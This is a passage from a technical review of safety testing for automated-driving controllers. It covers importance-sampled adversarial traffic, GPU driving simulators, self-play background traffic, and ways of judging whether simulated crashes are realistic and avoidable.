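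Feng, Yan and colleagues tested two controllers, one built from the same rules as the surrogate and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each run covered 400 m of simulated highway. For the two controllers, the program altered only 1.7% and 1.5% of nearby vehicles' actions, or about six per mile.

The learned controller crashed in 4.6% of runs in the altered traffic. After weighting, its crash rate was one per 1.54 million miles, so each crash counted on average as about 1/285,000 of a crash. The weighted rates for all five types of crash agreed with those from ordinary simulated traffic, within the precision of the test.

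To get an estimate within about 30%, testing the rule-based controller took 87,400 runs instead of 43.9 million, a speed-up of about 500 times. For the learned controller, the speed-up was about 6,000 times. These figures are rough. When Feng, Yan and colleagues repeated the tests ten times at each of three values of $\varepsilon$, the average speed-up was 240–385 times for the rule-based controller and 15,000–62,000 times for the learned one. Part of the variation may come from the stopping rule, because a test that ends once its estimated error is small can end before a rare crash with a large weight has appeared.

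On 500 processor cores, testing the rule-based controller still took only three to five minutes in the altered traffic, compared with 19 hours in ordinary traffic.

### Learning when to attack

The 2021 method relied on handcrafted estimates of danger and a fixed mixture. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability of an attack at each critical moment. The criticality measure still determines the adversary and its manoeuvre, and the network outputs the probability of that manoeuvre, between 0.001 and 0.999. The adversary's other actions share the remaining probability in their natural proportions.

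Dense reinforcement learning deletes the many time steps that don't affect whether a crash happens and links the critical ones directly. In one run, a car cut in and made the tested vehicle brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car moved into its path and caused a crash. Deleting the 28 uninformative steps between the two manoeuvres makes it easier to learn how the first contributed to the crash.

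Feng, Sun and colleagues first tried the technique on a simpler task, in which a network controlled eight vehicles and only had to cause crashes. The dense version discarded 99.3% of the steps and learned to raise the crash rate, while the ordinary version made no progress.

For measuring crash rates, causing as many crashes as possible is the wrong goal, since it may produce thousands of crashes that real traffic would almost never cause. The reward therefore aims to make the final estimate less variable:

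$$r=-\mathbb{1}_A\,W_{\pi}\,W_{b}$$

A run without a crash scores zero, and a run with a crash scores the product of two weights, $W_\pi$ for the traffic being trained and $W_b$ for the traffic used to collect the data. A weight is large when the altered traffic produces the crash less often than natural traffic does, so a single such crash would change the estimate sharply. Training lowers the score by making these crashes more frequent and their weights smaller.

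This works only if the data continue to include the heavily weighted crashes. When Feng, Sun and colleagues collected data with the traffic they were training, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Training can then improve the average reward by avoiding heavily weighted crashes, because a crash that never appears in the data adds no penalty. They solved this by collecting all the data with a fixed version of the traffic, in which the adversarial manoeuvre always had a 1% probability at critical moments.

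In 400 m runs on a two-lane highway, the trained traffic needed 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. At a simulated German roundabout, the speed-up was about 2,400 times. On a three-lane highway, lengthening each run from 400 m to 25 km reduced the speed-up from 2,300 to 940 times and raised the total distance needed from about 18,000 km to 45,000 km. A smaller speed-up is expected for longer runs, because they contain more critical moments and so multiply more ratios together.

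Feng, Sun and colleagues also tested a real car running the Autoware driving system on two tracks in Michigan, where it responded to simulated traffic. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 and 117 runs, a speed-up of about 100,000 times. But to keep the number of laps manageable, they replaced the measured driving behaviour with simpler models that add randomness to standard traffic rules. The results show that the method works with a real car, but the crash rates apply only to that simplified traffic.

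### A roundabout with a realistic crash rate

Tables of recorded frequencies are less suitable for busy junctions, where many drivers respond to each other at once. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralNDE, which learned to simulate a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor from roadside sensor recordings. A single neural network predicts the next movements of up to 32 vehicles together. NeuralNDE is meant to provide the ordinary traffic for tests like those above and contains no adversaries itself.

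The network alone produces too many crashes, because its training data contain very few dangerous moments to learn from. NeuralNDE therefore checks each predicted step for collisions. If it finds one, it lets the crash happen with a small probability and otherwise has a second network move the vehicles to safe positions. Yan and colleagues adjust this acceptance probability until the crash rate matches the police record:

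$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\times\frac{\text{recorded crash rate}}{\text{simulated crash rate}}$$

The recorded crash rate is 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ per kilometre, so if accepting 10% of predicted crashes produced a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, for example, the next attempt would accept about 3%. The finished simulation had a rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴.

That close match therefore comes mostly from fitting, and Yan and colleagues also fitted the mix of crash types. The near misses are better evidence of realism, because the distances between vehicles, and the times between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it, also resembled the recordings even though the calibration did not target them.

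NeuralNDE needs recordings and crash records from the place it simulates, so a tester can't switch to a different junction without data from there. Yan and colleagues suggest using learned models only at complex junctions and simple rules on the roads between them. They demonstrated this with one intersection and one roundabout, but their reference was traffic simulated in SUMO rather than real recordings.

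### What TeraSim measured

TeraSim, from Sun and colleagues, applies these ideas to the whole Mcity test site. It adds "adversities" to ordinary traffic, each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a rear-end adversity may trigger when a driver is within 20 m of a vehicle at least 5 m/s slower. Pedestrians can run across against a red light, cyclists can swerve, and roadworks can close a lane. The natural probabilities come from crash records, and dense reinforcement learning adjusts them during the test.

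In one crash that combined two adversities, a car cut in and Autoware braked to a complete stop, then pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it. If each adversity had a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 and the program raised both to 1 in 10, this crash would have a weight of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Sun and colleagues don't consider Autoware the main cause, but they say its cautious driving contributed. The same group's later tests, reported in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, also suggest overly cautious driving. Autoware avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in tests but overreacted in 81% of cases.

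TeraSim estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile for Autoware's planner from about 6,000 episodes, which took 936 hours of computing on several 36-core machines. This is more than 2,000 times the rate of 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ that Sun and colleagues give for human drivers. They report neither the number of crashes nor a margin of error, so the estimate's precision is unknown. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies in this field that publish failure rates without statistical evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes.

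This planner crashes often enough that a tester could check the estimated crash rate without importance sampling. At one crash per 240 miles, 24,000 miles of unaltered traffic would produce about 100 crashes, enough to measure the rate to within 10%. That is 1,200 hours of simulated driving at an average of 20 mph. If the two estimates disagreed, there would be an error in the weighting or the sampling. This check isn't practical for a controller as safe as a human driver, where the speed-up matters most.

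The 2026 assessment found 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile for Autoware, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware's apparent improvement relative to human drivers comes more from a higher human baseline than from better software. The baseline rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles, while Autoware's estimated crash rate fell by 28%. The testing also revealed that Autoware could stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and the developers fixed the problem.

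The background vehicles react during the run in all four projects, but the number of adversaries and the choice of roads differ.

| Project | Adversaries | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Feng, Yan and colleagues | At most one vehicle at a time | Simulated highway |
| Feng, Sun and colleagues | One vehicle at a time; eight when only causing crashes | Simulated highways, a German roundabout, two Michigan test tracks |
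| Yan and colleagues | None | Roundabouts in Ann Arbor and Germany |
| Sun and colleagues | Vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians that meet a trigger condition | Mcity |

### What "unbiased" leaves out

The Michigan researchers describe their estimates as unbiased, which Feng, Sun and colleagues define as having the same expected value as an estimate from their model of natural traffic. This doesn't guarantee that the model matches real traffic or that any single test will come close to the right answer.

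If the behaviour model is wrong, more test runs won't correct the estimated crash probability. Suppose real drivers cut in on automated cars twice as often as the recordings suggest. In the worked example, the true crash probability would be 0.0001, but the test would still settle on 0.00005. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people may drive differently around automated vehicles. Checking that the model matches the crash rate of human traffic can't rule this out, because those crashes don't involve an automated car.

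The 2021 model also has every driver choose a new action each second, with no lasting driving style. If 1% of drivers always tailgate, the model may instead give every driver a small chance of tailgating at each moment. The measured frequencies depend on the current gap and speed, which preserves some of the difference between drivers, but long periods of aggressive driving may still be too rare.

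**Missed failures.** Suppose the controller in the worked example also fails to notice some stopped cars, which causes a crash in another 1 in 20,000 natural runs. The surrogate would brake for a stopped car, so the program calculates no danger in these situations and doesn't make them more common. The true crash probability is now 0.0001, but there is a 96% chance that 1,000 altered runs include no crash of this kind. The estimate is then 0.00005, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of only 14%.

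In the other 4% of tests, at least one of these crashes occurs. Each follows a moment when the adversary could have cut in but didn't. Not cutting in has a probability of 0.9999 in natural traffic and 0.9 in the altered traffic, so the crash has a weight of 1.11, over a thousand times that of a crash after a cut-in. One such crash raises the estimate to 0.00116, almost 12 times the true value. The average over many repeated tests would be correct, but the estimate from nearly every individual test would be far off.

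*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that a test can greatly underestimate the probability of failure even in a very simple system. In that system, failures occur when a normally distributed number is very high or very low, but the tester samples only around the high values. If failure means a value above 4 or below −3, for example, the test will almost certainly report a failure probability of about 0.00003, while the true probability is about 0.0014. The reported error will look small because the sampled results vary little.

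A better surrogate reduces the risk of missing failures. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the traffic to the controller under test. Testers can also report how much of an estimate comes from its most heavily weighted crash. This would expose the unstable 4% of tests in the example, but not the 96% that missed a failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers error guarantees for a limited number of samples, but such guarantees can't correct a wrong model of human driving.

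Arief and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the failure probability rather than the probability itself. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure and some harmless cases, then estimate the probability of the whole region. The limit is guaranteed only if any case more extreme than a known failure is also a failure. That may be true of how hard a car ahead brakes, but it isn't true of when a car crosses a junction, because arriving much earlier or later than the tested vehicle is safe.

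## Fast simulators and traffic trained by self-play

TeraSim took 936 hours of computing to run about 6,000 test episodes. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) report in *Waymax* that their simulator runs 44,000 recorded scenes in under two minutes on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Such simulators are fast because they leave things out, and each omission hides certain failures. These simulators have also made a new kind of background traffic practical, in which vehicles are driven by policies trained among copies of themselves.

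### How one processor runs many scenes

A GPU is fast when it does the same calculation on many numbers at once, so these simulators advance a batch of scenes together. In Fu and colleagues' benchmark, one GPU took 0.92 milliseconds to advance a single scene with up to 128 road users and 2.86 milliseconds to advance 16 such scenes. A CPU took 129 milliseconds for one scene. Of the 2.86 milliseconds the GPU took for 16 scenes, moving the road users took about half a millisecond. Scoring took most of the rest, mainly to check whether any road users had left the road.

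Memory limits how many scenes a simulator can run at once. In *GPUDrive*, Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) ran out of memory when they tried to run more than 16 Waymax scenes together. Their own simulator reserves memory only for the road users in each scene. It also drops unnecessary points from straight stretches of road, which shrinks the maps by a factor of 10 to 15. A scene with 50 vehicles has 1,225 pairs that might collide, so GPUDrive rules out pairs too far apart to touch before checking the rest.

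PufferDrive is a rebuilt version of GPUDrive that wastes less time between simulation and learning. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng et al., 2025) reports 320,000 training steps per second, compared with 50,000 for GPUDrive on the same consumer GPU (the text also gives about 30,000). Training vehicles to reach their goals in 80% of cases took four minutes instead of 1.7 hours. The simulator includes a sample CARLA map and a converter for Waymo scenes, according to Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive* documentation.

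### What the shortcuts hide

Batching helps only if the driving controller can run in the batch too. A small neural network can choose actions for thousands of vehicles in one calculation, but Apollo and Autoware are each a large collection of programs that handles one scene at a time. The simulation also pauses while the controller computes. If a controller took half a second to respond to the cut-in, a real car would travel 7.5 m before responding, but a batched test would leave out that movement.

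These simulators usually use a bicycle model in which tyres cannot lose grip, so a test cannot find a skid on a wet bend. In Waymax's version, which GPUDrive also offers, turning does not depend on the vehicle's length, so a truck can turn as tightly as a small car. Fu and colleagues treat any braking above 6 m/s² as physically impossible, which makes some collisions unavoidable that a real car could avoid. At 6 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s needs almost 19 m to stop, compared with 14 m at Kesting and colleagues' limit of 8 m/s².

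Without rendered images, the controller receives the positions of other road users directly, so the test cannot detect when a camera misses a dark car at night. GPUDrive can simulate laser beams to find which objects are hidden, but it treats all objects as boxes of the same height, so a low car hides more than it really would. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies self-play to end-to-end systems, which drive from sensor data.

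PufferDrive 2.0 does not support traffic lights, so a controller that ignores red lights can pass every test there. It also does not support overpasses, and on a flat map a car on a bridge would collide with a car directly underneath.

### What a throughput figure counts

Kazemkhani and colleagues define throughput as

$$\text{vehicle-steps per second}=\frac{S\sum_{k=1}^{N}|A_k|}{\Delta T}$$

where $S$ is the number of steps, $|A_k|$ is the number of road users in scene $k$, $N$ is the number of scenes and $\Delta T$ is the computing time in seconds. With 50 vehicles in every scene, this figure is 50 times the number of scene-steps per second.

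GPUDrive peaks at 2.3 million by this definition, which includes cyclists, pedestrians and parked cars. When Kazemkhani and colleagues counted only road users that start more than 2 m from their goal, an average of about 11 per scene, the peak was around 200,000.

Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies for BehaviorBench in PufferDrive at 1.7 million vehicle-steps per second on eight GPUs. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so one second of computing produced about 47 vehicle-hours of driving. If every scene had 50 vehicles and only one was the tested vehicle, about 57 minutes of that would be test driving.

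Even at 57 minutes of test driving per second, it would be practical to measure a small controller's crash rate without importance sampling. Measuring a human-like crash rate to within 10% requires about 34 million miles, as calculated earlier, which would take about three weeks at an average of 20 mph. The result would still be only as accurate as the traffic model, and a full driving system could not run nearly so fast.

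Distelzweig and colleagues put PufferDrive's step rate at roughly 9,000 times that of nuPlan, but the gain in an ordinary planner test is much smaller. When they ran the same rule-based planner on the same 100 scenes, using one processor core for each simulator, a 15-second scene took 1.84 seconds in BehaviorBench and 27.25 seconds in nuPlan, a speed-up of 14.8 times. Running one scene on one core loses most of the benefit of batching, and the planner also takes time. A controller that needs 50 milliseconds per decision takes 7.5 seconds to make 150 decisions, however fast the simulator is.

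### Replay and rules at high speed

V-Max (Charraut, Tournaire et al., 2025), which is built on Waymax, normally uses log replay to drive the background vehicles. The team rejected Waymax's reactive traffic, in which vehicles follow their recorded paths at speeds set by the Intelligent Driver Model, because vehicles that reach the end of their paths carry on in a straight line regardless of the road. Parked cars are already at the end of their paths, so they set off at once.

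V-Max can also run ReGentS, which changes recorded paths into attacks. Charraut and colleagues show one attack that their controller escaped but give no failure rate. They say the method does not apply to most scenes, for example because the tested vehicle is waiting at a red light or has no other road users nearby.

Their experiments show how much a controller can depend on its training data. A controller trained on Waymo scenes completed 97.3% of Waymo test scenes without a failure, but only 87.7% of nuPlan scenes. One trained on nuPlan completed 95.3% of nuPlan scenes and 76.8% of Waymo scenes. It collided in 7.3% of the Waymo scenes and left the road in 1.3%. Running a red light is the only other failure counted, so it must explain most of the remaining 14.6%. A controller trained on both datasets completed 96.2% of Waymo scenes and 95.4% of nuPlan scenes.

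The traffic used in training also affects how often a controller collides. Fu and colleagues trained one controller among rule-based Intelligent Driver Model vehicles, and it collided in 6.5% of scenes with that traffic but in 25.2% with log replay. A controller trained with log replay collided in 8.7% of replayed scenes and 4.9% of scenes with rule-based traffic. Rule-based vehicles stop for the controller, so training among them does little to teach it to avoid them.

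### One policy in every vehicle

In self-play, the same policy drives every vehicle. Each vehicle has its own observations, goal and reward, but all their experience trains one network. A scene with 50 vehicles therefore provides 50 training examples per step, and the vehicles learn to react to each other without imitating recorded driving.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest demonstration, GIGAFLOW, which runs 38,400 scenes at once with up to 150 road users in each. Its maps are eight synthetic road networks totalling 136 km, which the program randomly stretches, skews and mirrors. Vehicles start at random places and drive to random goals.

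GIGAFLOW simulates 4.4 billion vehicle-steps per hour, or 1.2 million per second, on eight GPUs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues equate this with 42 years of driving per hour, or about 102 vehicle-hours per second. BehaviorBench's training runs more steps per second but covers only 47 vehicle-hours in that time. GIGAFLOW's steps are longer, at about 0.3 seconds each by these figures, and step rates are comparable only when the steps are equally long.

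GIGAFLOW uses reward conditioning to make copies of one policy drive differently. Each vehicle's reward combines terms for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane, obeying signals and driving smoothly. GIGAFLOW draws the weights on these terms at random and feeds them to the network as input. The network learns to adapt its driving to the weights, so a tester can later choose a driving style by setting them, without retraining. During training, a vehicle has no access to its neighbours' weights, so the policy has to cope with drivers whose style it can't observe.

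Distelzweig and colleagues use the same technique and publish the settings for three styles. Here are some of them:

| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above which the vehicle loses reward | 45 m/s | 20 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Time to collision below which it loses reward | 1 s | 3 s | 8 s |
| Penalty for a collision at 10 m/s | 1.3 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the car that cuts in ahead of one of these vehicles leaves it a time to collision of 2.4 seconds. An aggressive vehicle can stay that close without losing points, but a normal or cautious one loses 0.1 points per step until the time to collision rises above its threshold.

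With weights that favour safety, GIGAFLOW's vehicles drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, while human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. This comparison overstates the policy's advantage, because the policy was driving among copies of itself with similarly careful settings. It also did well among unfamiliar vehicles, with 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged their own policy to be at fault in only five of these.

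The simulator is not public, so the result is hard to check. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) works towards reproducing it in PufferDrive, but does not try to match GIGAFLOW's benchmark scores. The project's long-term aim is driving in Tartu, Estonia.

Self-play can also produce driving habits that people don't have. According to *SPACeR* (2025), policies trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with human drivers. The paper therefore adds a reward for driving as a model of human traffic would.

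*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that training on more maps reduced collisions far more than adding human data. A self-play policy trained on ten maps caused collisions in 42.8% of tests among Intelligent Driver Model vehicles, compared with 28.9% for 100 maps, 5.8% for 1,000 and 3.8% for 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the 100-map version lowered its rate to 16.8%, while adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8%.

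### Aggressive traffic is not an adversary

An aggressive vehicle from BehaviorBench earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1.3 for a collision at 10 m/s, so its reward doesn't encourage it to seek a crash. An adversary's reward rises when the tested vehicle fails. In the cut-in, the aggressive vehicle merges 12 m ahead of the tested vehicle only if that helps it reach its goal, whereas an adversary would search for the gap at which the tested controller brakes too late.

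The aggressive car's input does not identify the tested vehicle. Every controller therefore faces the same driving policy, and all 49 background vehicles can drive aggressively without any search. However, if a weakness is specific to one controller, this traffic exposes it only by chance.

Asymmetric self-play lies between the two. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, train a teacher to create scenes that a student fails but that the teacher itself can solve. The program picks some vehicles at random as adversaries and runs the scene twice from the same starting point. In one run, the teacher drives the adversaries and the student drives the rest. In the other, the teacher drives everyone. The teacher's reward is

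$$R_T=C_{\text{student}}-C_{\text{teacher}}+\beta I$$

where $C_{\text{student}}$ is the number of student-driven vehicles that collide in the first run, $C_{\text{teacher}}$ is the number of vehicles that collide in the second, and $I$ is higher when both runs resemble recorded driving. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this resemblance counts. If one student vehicle hits an adversary and the teacher avoids the crash, the first two terms give 1 − 0 = 1. If the same two vehicles also collide in the second run, they give 1 − 2 = −1, so unavoidable crashes don't pay.

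The teacher could still exploit the setup by attacking only when the student is driving. To prevent this, the program replays the adversaries' actions from one run in the other. The student earns its reward by avoiding collisions and driving realistically, and improves along with the teacher.

On more than 100 hand-designed dangerous highway scenes, the trained student collided in 8.2% of cases, compared with 12.7% after training with KING's attacks and 13.7% after ordinary self-play. Training without the solvability term lowered the rate to 2.1%, but that student made extreme evasive manoeuvres in normal traffic and collided in 1.8% of ordinary highway tests, where the full version had no collisions.

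When Zhang, Biswas and colleagues froze the student, the teacher became steadily better at making it fail, so against a fixed controller it acts much like an ordinary adversary. It can also target a new controller without retraining. The team used this ability to generate training scenes for two driving systems that work from laser data, and neither then collided on the dangerous highway scenes. When trained on scenes from KING's method instead, the systems collided in 6.2% and 50.9% of cases. The teacher's scenes are therefore useful for training, but these results don't measure how many faults it would find in a finished controller. The tester can't choose the type of scene. The experiments used recorded highways and city scenes from Argoverse 2.

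### The same planners in eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, published in May 2026, tests whether planners can cope with traffic they did not train with. Its scenes come from Waymo's validation data and contain up to 128 road users. The planner drives one vehicle, a traffic model drives the other vehicles, and pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements. An interface to nuPlan lets the same planners run there too.

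Distelzweig and colleagues made two sets of 1,000 scenes. Random1k is a random sample, and Interactive1k contains the scenes with the highest interaction scores. The score depends most on how many other paths cross the tested vehicle's path and how long the time to collision stays below three seconds. They halved a scene's score if the vehicle could reach its goal without turning or changing lanes.

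A planner gets zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or does not reach its goal. Otherwise, its score depends on how well it keeps to its lane and how comfortably it drives. The table shows the average scores out of 100 on Interactive1k.

| Background traffic | Intelligent Driver Model planner | PDM-Closed | SMART | Self-play planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 15.1 | 24.1 | 28.1 | 45.1 | 57.1 |
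| Self-play without styles | 20.6 | 29.2 | 33.8 | 59.5 | 74.0 |
| SMART | 15.7 | 30.4 | 36.8 | 47.2 | 62.9 |
| Log replay | 12.2 | 20.7 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.4 |
| Aggressive | 11.2 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 46.5 | 53.2 |
| Normal | 8.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Cautious | 5.4 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 40.1 | 39.1 |
| Mixture of the three styles | 7.8 | 12.7 | 14.9 | 42.6 | 44.9 |

The hybrid uses PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, when at least one of its 15 candidate paths is acceptable. If none is acceptable, the hybrid simulates the self-play policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the best.

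Changing the traffic can reverse how planners rank, as in Peng and colleagues' tests. On Random1k, PDM-Closed scores 63.9 and the self-play planner 58.1 when the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model. In cautious traffic, the self-play planner leads with 52.3 to PDM-Closed's 47.7.

The self-play planner also does best among vehicles trained by self-play. On Interactive1k, it caused collisions in 0.5% of scenes with self-play traffic, 4.0% with the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model and 21.2% with log replay. Replay exaggerates the problem because its vehicles never make room, but that doesn't explain the higher rate with rule-based traffic. That rate showed no steady improvement over 100 billion vehicle-steps of training.

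Distelzweig and colleagues describe GIGAFLOW's reward conditioning as a convincing solution that needs enormous amounts of training. Their own conditioned policy, set to the normal style, still caused collisions in 3.7% of Interactive1k scenes with rule-based traffic. This is hardly better than the other policy's 4.0%, although the two policies also differ in their rewards and vehicle control.

### Why cautious traffic can be harder

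All five planners scored lower in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic on Interactive1k. They reached their goals less often and caused more collisions:

| Planner | Goal reached: aggressive | Goal reached: cautious | Caused a collision: aggressive | Caused a collision: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 11.4% | 5.5% | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| PDM-Closed | 21.3% | 8.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
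| SMART | 28.7% | 12.0% | 17.9% | 35.7% |
| Self-play planner | 79.3% | 69.6% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Hybrid | 73.9% | 60.1% | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Cautious vehicles hold up PDM-Closed because they drive slowly, leave large gaps and wait at junctions, and it cannot change lanes to pass them. In a nine-second scene, a planner stuck behind a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 90 m, so it can't reach a goal 120 m away and scores zero even if it drives safely. In about 81% of the scenes with cautious traffic, PDM-Closed neither reached its goal nor committed a fault that BehaviorBench counts.

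The extra collisions may instead come from how cautious vehicles brake and yield. These vehicles lose reward whenever their time to collision is below eight seconds. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, this encourages them to brake while the car ahead is still almost 40 m away. PDM-Closed predicts that other vehicles will hold their speed, so it may collide with one that brakes early. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that SMART's learned model of interaction also works poorly with vehicles that yield. In one of their examples, a cautious car waiting at a junction reverses to make room for another.

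The simulator probably adds to the difference because it removes vehicles that reach their goals, leave the road or collide. Aggressive vehicles drive faster and take more risks, so they are likely to disappear sooner and leave the planner with an emptier road.

The names of the styles are also misleading. On Interactive1k, aggressive vehicles were on average 5.4 m from the recorded vehicles' positions at the same moment, compared with 14.1 m for cautious ones. The aggressive style is closer to the speeds at which people drove, while cautious vehicles are unusually slow. A tester looking for unsafe driving should therefore consider the collision rates separately from the overall score.

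## Judging whether a failure is realistic and avoidable

A high collision rate can come from a bad controller or from unrealistic traffic. To tell them apart, a tester needs to know whether a vehicle could move as the adversary did, whether a driver plausibly would, how often drivers do so, and whether the tested vehicle could have avoided the crash. A scenario can pass one of these checks and fail another, as some variations on the cut-in show.

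| What the other car does | Could a car do it? | Would a driver? | How often? | Avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in 12 m ahead and holds its speed | Yes | Yes | Now and then | Yes, with gentle braking |
| Cuts in 4 m ahead without warning | Yes | Yes, if inattentive | Rarely | Not with a 1-second reaction time |
| Approaches slowly on the wrong side of a wide road | Yes | Yes, if lost or drunk | Very rarely | Yes |
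| Jumps sideways into the lane, 60 m ahead | No | No | Never | Yes |

Realistic motion is no evidence that a crash was avoidable, so *SaFeR* checks the two separately.

How often a failure would occur in real traffic is the hardest thing to establish. The Michigan researchers can estimate it from weighted crash counts because their traffic model gives every action a probability of occurring in natural driving. Most other methods check only that the adversary's behaviour is possible or plausible.

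### Limits on motion

Checking physical limits catches the crudest errors. A car on a curve of radius $r$ at speed $v$ has a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$, so a limit of 6 m/s² rules out any radius below 37.5 m at 15 m/s. At 3 m/s, the same limit would allow a radius of 1.5 m, far tighter than a car can steer. A check therefore also needs a limit on curvature ($1/r$), which Zeng and colleagues include.

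Researchers set different limits on braking. Fu and colleagues treat braking above 6 m/s² as impossible, while Kesting and colleagues allow 8 m/s². In BehaviorBench, Distelzweig and colleagues count anything above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, which lowers a planner's score but doesn't fail it. An emergency stop at 7 m/s² would therefore be impossible by Fu and colleagues' standard but only uncomfortable by BehaviorBench's.

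*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* presents SAGE, a generator of attacks on recorded scenes that uses a gradual penalty instead of a hard limit. For an acceleration or turning rate $x$ with threshold $x_{\text{lim}}$, each time step costs

$$\ln\left(1+e^{|x|-x_{\text{lim}}}\right)$$

The thresholds are 7 m/s² for speeding up or braking, 6 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 0.8 radians per second for turning. The program multiplies each penalty by five and averages over the path. A car that drives straight at constant speed still scores about 1.87, mostly from the turning term, so a score of 2 is nearly perfect. Because of the averaging, brief violations raise the score only slightly. Over eight seconds, braking at 10 m/s² for a tenth of a second adds only 0.19, although braking that hard exceeds Kesting and colleagues' limit for a real car.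 A separate behavioural penalty covers turning through more than half a circle and turning sharply at very low speed, as a car would if it spun on the spot.

The off-road rate is the simplest check against the map, but its value depends on whether it counts runs or vehicles. If the adversary leaves the road in every run while the other 48 background vehicles stay on it, the rate is 100% of runs but 2% of vehicles. The rate also depends on the map, since a car that pulls onto the shoulder counts as off the road if the imported map is missing the shoulder.

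### Comparing an attack with recorded driving

A path can respect every limit and still be unlike anything people do, so many researchers compare the distribution of simulated speeds or accelerations with the recorded one. The Wasserstein distance measures the difference between the two distributions as the smallest average change needed to turn one into the other. If four recorded accelerations are 0, 0, 1 and 1 m/s² and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 1 and 5 m/s², one value has to change by 4 m/s², so the distance is 4/4 = 1 m/s².

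As a reference for this distance, Zeng and colleagues compared random halves of their recordings with each other and found distances of 0.15 m/s² on nuScenes and 0.10 m/s² on CommonRoad. The adversaries in their valid scenes were 0.89 m/s² from the recordings on nuScenes and 1.08 m/s² on CommonRoad, up from 0.47 and 0.04 m/s² before the attack. About half the mismatch on nuScenes was therefore present before the attack, because a diffusion model had generated the starting paths.

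An attack is supposed to be unusual, so a large distance isn't necessarily a defect. A small distance can still hide unrealistic driving, because the measure ignores the order of events. A car that switches between braking and accelerating ten times a second can have the same accelerations overall as one that brakes once and speeds up once. Comparing jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, reveals the difference. But on nuScenes, Zeng and colleagues' adversaries matched recorded jerk better after the attack than before it, because the editing smoothed out jitter in the diffusion model's paths.

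A traffic prior can judge the sequence as well. *SaFeR* gives a scenario $S$ that starts from state $s_0$ the probability

$$P(S\mid s_0)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(w_t\mid s_{<t},M)$$

where $w_t$ is the move at step $t$, $s_{<t}$ is everything that happened before it and $M$ is the map. Suppose a cut-in takes six moves. If the model gives each a probability of 0.02, the whole manoeuvre has a probability of 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Six moves with a probability of 0.1 each come to 10⁻⁶, about 16,000 times as much. Only paths with the same number of steps are comparable, because every extra move lowers the product.

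The prior is also least reliable for rare manoeuvres, which is where the tester needs it most. SaFeR tries to avoid very unlikely moves by considering only the 20 most likely ones, but a move can rank in the top 20 and still be very unlikely. If five moves share 99.9% of the probability on an empty road, the twentieth may be something almost no driver would do.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents score is a single number that compares eight seconds of simulated traffic with Waymo's recordings on motion, interaction between road users and fit with the map. The score is easy to misread because even random driving gets 0.41 on the Interactive1k scenes, where Distelzweig and colleagues measured 0.80 for the recordings themselves. The Intelligent Driver Model scored 0.67 overall but 0.25 for motion alone, half that of the recordings. BehaviorBench's aggressive and cautious vehicles both scored 0.68, although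 the cautious ones were almost three times as far from the recorded positions.

### How an average hides one absurd adversary

Most realism scores pool all the vehicles in a scene. Suppose the adversary's acceleration is wrong by 5 m/s² throughout a run, while the other 48 background vehicles match the recordings exactly. The Wasserstein distance over all 49 vehicles is then at most 5/49, or about 0.10 m/s². That is no more than the distance between two halves of the CommonRoad recordings, so the pooled score would look perfect. Adding more vehicles that match the recordings would reduce the distance further.

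The same dilution affects any average over up to 128 road users. Some scores don't include the attack. For example, the realism score of 0.77 that *SaFeR* reports on Waymo scenes describes its traffic model in general driving, before the program selects moves for an adversary. Testers can avoid both problems by scoring the adversary separately during the attack, as Zeng and colleagues do, and by reporting its worst moment as well as its average.

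### How much braking the cut-in needs

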